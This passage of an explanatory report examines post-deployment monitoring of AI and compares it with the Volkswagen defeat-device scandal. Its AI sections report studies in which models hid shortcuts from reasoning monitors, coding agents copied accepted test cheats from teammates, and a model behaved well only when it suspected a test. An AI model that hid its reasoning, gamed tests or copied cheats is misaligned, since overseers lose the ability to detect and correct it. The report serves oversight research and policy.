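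Monitoring can also miss whole groups of transcripts if they never reach the reviewer, however accurate that reviewer is. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, lists an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal a purpose that the code does not. If an agent writes that it can't solve the problem and will return the expected answer instead, a reviewer needs no further evidence. But written reasoning can omit the real causes of behaviour. For this reason, although Vaid's agents often said they cheated because earlier cheats had been accepted, Vaid gave more weight to experiments that changed only the label on a cheat.

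Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

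*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. A monitor that searched the reasoning for those words would have recorded a large improvement while the work was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, although this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model.

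A more careful monitor would read all the reasoning and count every admitted shortcut. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start and 1,260 in a similar set at the end, an increase of 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The monitor would show a fall of about 10% in shortcuts, although the actual number had risen by a quarter and the number not mentioned in the reasoning had quadrupled. To notice the increase, the provider would have to find shortcuts by examining the code, then check how many of them appeared in the reasoning. Google had to make that comparison to calculate its two percentages, and a provider could repeat it on a sample of real transcripts after each update.

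Google shares this problem with Anthropic, which exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to Mowshowitz's commentary. The value of reasoning as a signal also depends on how much a model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this kind of control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

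### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's code. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether one agent's cheating affects the others. In the basic set-up, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' submitted code. An automatic check labelled each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty, and rejected otherwise.

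Only 4% of agents that saw nothing but honest work in the record cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, but other OpenAI models also responded to accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
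| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's models generally avoid cheating. According to Vaid, Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Detecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. A provider that counted only the cheats its reviewer caught would have considered the monitoring almost perfect. In another experiment, a note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

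Two explanations are plausible, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat the label as permission, since they copied identical code much more often when it was labeled "accepted". The record also gives them a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied code marked as rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent could see unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

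Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so nobody knows how often such chains start in commercial use. But they show that an agent's behaviour alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team, even when the model and the rules stay the same. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and these results suggest what this could involve in practice. The analysis would have to cover what each agent had read before it acted, because a transcript of the agent's own commands would not show where the cheat came from. A coding agent would come under the requirement only as part of a high-risk system, and it is arguable whether 16 copies of one model working as a team count as "other" systems.

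Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and warning the team before then. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

### Evidence that only insiders can see

AI companies control their models' transcripts and reasoning, which might make those models look bad, so outsiders usually have to judge the monitoring from what a company chooses to publish. In October 2026, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, the researchers thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested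 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

They still thought Anthropic was probably right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reasoning will not hold if the models become more capable and the monitoring stays the same.

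The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and could not check the monitoring against the transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. It did use a similar right on an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which METR published 16 days later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

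That is a legitimate concern for research plans, but it applies less to monitoring results. Without revealing how it trains its models, a company could publish how many transcripts it reviewed, how many cases of gaming it confirmed and an estimate, based on random samples, of how many it missed. Companies sometimes agree to more openness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents they use internally, and METR states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

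## Volkswagen's emissions software and measurement on the road

Anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust, whereas outsiders need an AI company's permission to read its transcripts. Researchers tested two Volkswagen diesels on the road in 2013, and just over two years later the company admitted that its software cheated the official emissions test. People wrote that software deliberately, and it involved no machine learning. The case is still a good test of monitoring after sale, because the cars had gamed their specification from the start and routine checks had missed it for about seven years.

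### How the software recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide. Nitrogen dioxide pollution from all sources was a factor in about 72,000 premature deaths in the EU in 2012. The US limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre. To check a car against the limit, a laboratory puts it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver then follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust.

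Because the test schedule is fixed, a car's computer can detect it. The inputs to Volkswagen's software included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the test rollers, for example, a car speeds up and slows down for many minutes without anyone steering. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

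In some of the cars, running the controls fully used extra fuel because they had a lean NOx trap, which stores NOx and must be cleared regularly. Others injected a urea solution into the exhaust to turn NOx into nitrogen and water, so running the controls fully meant the owner had to refill a tank more often. Gieseke and Gerbrandy's (2017) *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, written for the European Parliament, lists lower fuel consumption, fewer refills and cheaper parts among the reasons why carmakers in general weaken the controls outside the test.

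### European warnings without enforcement

European officials had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. In 2007 the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, began testing cars with portable emissions measurement systems, which sit in the car and sample its exhaust as it drives. In 2011 the Centre published results for 12 cars, six of them diesels. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the diesels' average NOx emissions were two to four times the EU limit, and reached 14 times the limit on some parts of the drives.

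Two of the six diesels were Volkswagens, but the study identified the cars only by letters. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions* disclosed the brands in 2015. It explains that the researchers were testing whether road measurement was feasible, not whether particular models obeyed the law. They had rented most of the cars and could not check their maintenance. The disclosure does not show that either Volkswagen contained the cheating software.

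The European laboratory test could also explain the high readings without a defeat device. Last updated in 1997, it used low speeds and put little load on the engine, and carmakers tuned their cars to it. Most diesels exceeded the limit on the road, so one that cheated outright would not have stood out. The Commission therefore began designing a better test. This was sensible, but it did nothing about cars already on sale, and it was slow. Participants in a 2010 workshop expected the new procedure to be ready by the end of 2012, but national representatives did not adopt the first part until May 2015. Gieseke and Gerbrandy blame industry pressure and resistance from some member states for part of the delay.

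In April 2012, an internal e-mail from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre described a diesel car that met its emissions limits only between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the official test. The temperature at which the engine started also affected its behaviour for at least 20 minutes, about as long as the test lasted. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of “hard” cycle beating". No action followed, and the department's leaders later told the inquiry that nobody had informed them. In January 2013, Denmark's environment minister complained to two commissioners that the timetable for road tests was unacceptable.

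No European authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015. The Commission defended its inaction by citing a lack of evidence that carmakers were using them. Gieseke and Gerbrandy reject this defence because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

### The West Virginia study

The discovery came from a project that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, started to show European lawmakers that diesels could have low NOx emissions. Because the American limit was much stricter than the European one, the ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012 to test diesels sold in the United States, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers who did the work. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that their team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about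 $69,000.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars from model years 2012 and 2013. The researchers first checked each car's computer for fault codes and found none. With portable instruments on board, they then drove five routes in California that covered highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one of the cars, Car B, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, let them test two of the cars on the rollers at its certification laboratory.

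| Car | NOx control | Official test cycle in the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lean NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the cars with the two highest ranges as Volkswagens.

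Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts could not explain the difference, because they usually increase NOx emissions and only the laboratory test included one. The researchers had also compared their portable instruments with the laboratory's equipment, so a measurement error of that size was unlikely.

Car B averaged about six times the limit on its long drive but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its emission controls could evidently work outside the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They discussed technical reasons for some of the high readings and cautioned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions.

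### From the readings to the admission

Road measurements could show that a car emitted too much, but not why. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) published a larger analysis, which included the American data and covered 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. It added to the evidence that the problem was widespread but did not identify a defeat device.

American regulators pressed Volkswagen for the cause. In December 2014 the company began a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem. According to the EPA's notice of violation, California's regulator then tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. None of Volkswagen's technical explanations fitted the results, and the two agencies would not approve its 2016 diesels without a better explanation. The EPA told the European inquiry that it had been suspicious partly because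 NOx emissions on a test cycle were higher after a warm start than after a cold one, the reverse of the normal pattern.

On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the West Virginia researchers submitted their report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, covering roughly 482,000 cars. A second notice in November covered larger engines, and the American total eventually reached about 590,000. Volkswagen acknowledged that 11 million cars worldwide contained a defeat device, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

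### Why routine checks missed the software

Regulators checked cars after sale, but mostly by repeating the test the cars had already passed. Thompson and colleagues explain that in the United States, these checks returned cars to the rollers after at least 50,000 miles of driving. This could catch a worn-out catalyst, but the software would detect the test again. American rules required on-road emissions checks for heavy trucks but not for cars.

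European checks were weaker still. Manufacturers did most of the testing of cars in service, in their own laboratories and on the same test cycle, and authorities often looked only at documents. Article 72 of the EU AI Act likewise makes providers responsible for monitoring their own products. A regulator could have repeated the European test every month for years and got steady results within the legal limit.

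The cars reported no faults, and drivers had no reason to complain because they could not tell how much NOx their cars were emitting. Reading the software was impractical. Experts told the European inquiry that without the maker's help, this would require lengthy reverse engineering that might still fail.

The portable instruments detected the excess emissions because they measured the regulated pollutant, NOx, on ordinary roads, where the software had turned down the emissions controls. The people using them were also independent of Volkswagen and had no reason to prefer a low reading.

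The Joint Research Centre's road tests had the same advantages, so good measurement alone cannot explain why only the American tests led to enforcement. An important difference was the authorities' powers. The EPA sets the standards, approves the cars and is responsible for air quality, so it could demand an explanation from a company that needed its approval. In Europe, only the national authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval, and the Commission saw the search for defeat devices as the member states' job. The American study also included Car C, which met a strict limit on most routes. This made it harder to argue that high emissions were unavoidable.

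### Road tests, spot checks and outside testers

After the scandal, the EU sped up the road test it had been preparing and added several checks on cars already in use. The European Court of Auditors describes the main changes and their limits.

| Reform | What it involves | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Road test before approval | Portable instruments measure NOx in real traffic | At first, diesels could emit 168 mg/km, about twice the laboratory limit of 80 |
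| Declared emission strategies | Since 2016, makers must disclose when and why software changes the controls | Authorities depend on disclosure unless later tests reveal an undeclared strategy |
| Checks of cars in service | Authorities must road-test some of the models they have approved | France, Spain and Luxembourg each had to check only about five models |
| Market surveillance | From 2020, countries test one vehicle per 40,000 new registrations, and at least a fifth of these for exhaust emissions | The Netherlands might test only three cars a year for emissions |
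| Third-party testing | Recognised independent bodies may test cars, and makers must provide the necessary data | Portable equipment can cost about €80,000, plus the cost of each test |

The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year, which would match or exceed the EPA's average of 40 a year between 2009 and 2013. The Commission also gained the power to suspend approvals and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle if national authorities had not already done so.

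Outside testers can sometimes use cheaper equipment, which makes wide coverage affordable. Roadside sensors and simpler on-board devices are less accurate, but they can usually identify cars that greatly exceed the limit, and a laboratory or full road test can then confirm the result. The West Virginia researchers would not have needed great precision to notice emissions at 15 times the limit.

The road test is also a specification that carmakers can game. It excludes temperatures below −7 °C and aggressive driving, so a company could design a car to keep emissions low only under the conditions the test covers. The Court of Auditors suggests also testing cars outside those conditions. Commission guidance from 2017 recommends varying the standard conditions unpredictably, which makes it harder for software to recognise a test. The EPA announced screening for defeat devices one week after its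 first notice to Volkswagen.

### Whether real emissions fell

New diesels became much cleaner. By November 2018, 463 types on sale in Germany had met the 168 mg/km limit in the road test. Earlier Euro 5 diesels had averaged about 800 mg/km on the road, and earlier Euro 6 diesels about 450 mg/km. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer cars' figure comes from a test their makers knew they had to pass. But the Court of Auditors attributes the improvement mainly to better exhaust-cleaning equipment, such as urea systems, which suggests that much of it was real.

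The evidence on older cars is less encouraging. Volkswagen recalled more than eight million cars in the EU, and most recalls by carmakers were software updates. The auditors found very few public test results for recalled cars. In one set of tests, Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs measured nine vehicles on a laboratory motorway cycle and found an average emissions reduction of 25% and average emissions of 590 mg/km, more than three times the Euro 5 limit. In the United States, Volkswagen had to bring its cars below the legal limit or scrap them, and the EPA tested the modifications.

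The European Commission's *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023) reports that nobody had found evidence of a defeat device since 2020. This is more informative than the lack of evidence before 2015 because authorities now look for these devices, though they test only a small share of the cars on the road.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Volkswagen's software resembles a language model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

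Other carmakers' conduct more closely resembles shortcut learning. Some sold cars that reduced their emission controls when the air was colder than 17 °C, not far below the range of the European test, or after the engine had run for about as long as the test lasted. Manufacturers said these settings protected the engine, which EU law allows in some cases. The controls worked best under the conditions in which regulators measured them, so the cars did not need to detect a test. A model that has learned a shortcut also works best on data like its test data, although no engineer has chosen the conditions under which it fails.

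That lack of intent makes a learned system harder to investigate. When regulators demanded an explanation, people at Volkswagen knew the answer. The maker of a diagnostic model may not know that the model relies on chest drains, and would have to run new experiments to find out. But a company that has made an honest mistake has less reason to obstruct an investigation. The manufacturer of the care-management software cooperated with the researchers, while Volkswagen gave regulators explanations that did not fit the evidence.

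NOx is also unusually easy to measure. The same instrument works on any manufacturer's car, gives a result during the drive and doesn't depend on the car's own computer. Researchers have no comparable instrument for a patient's need for care or the quality of a chatbot's advice. Even the time when sepsis begins depends on which definition of sepsis they use. Cars are also easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can rent one, while checking a hospital's software requires patients' records.

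Finally, the law set a numerical limit on emissions, so anyone who read that a car had emitted 15 to 35 times that limit could see that something was wrong without knowing how the engine worked. The EU AI Act sets no such figure for accuracy. If outsiders found that a device detected only 40% of untreated collapsed lungs, they would have strong evidence of a poor product, but they would still have to argue about what figure the law required.
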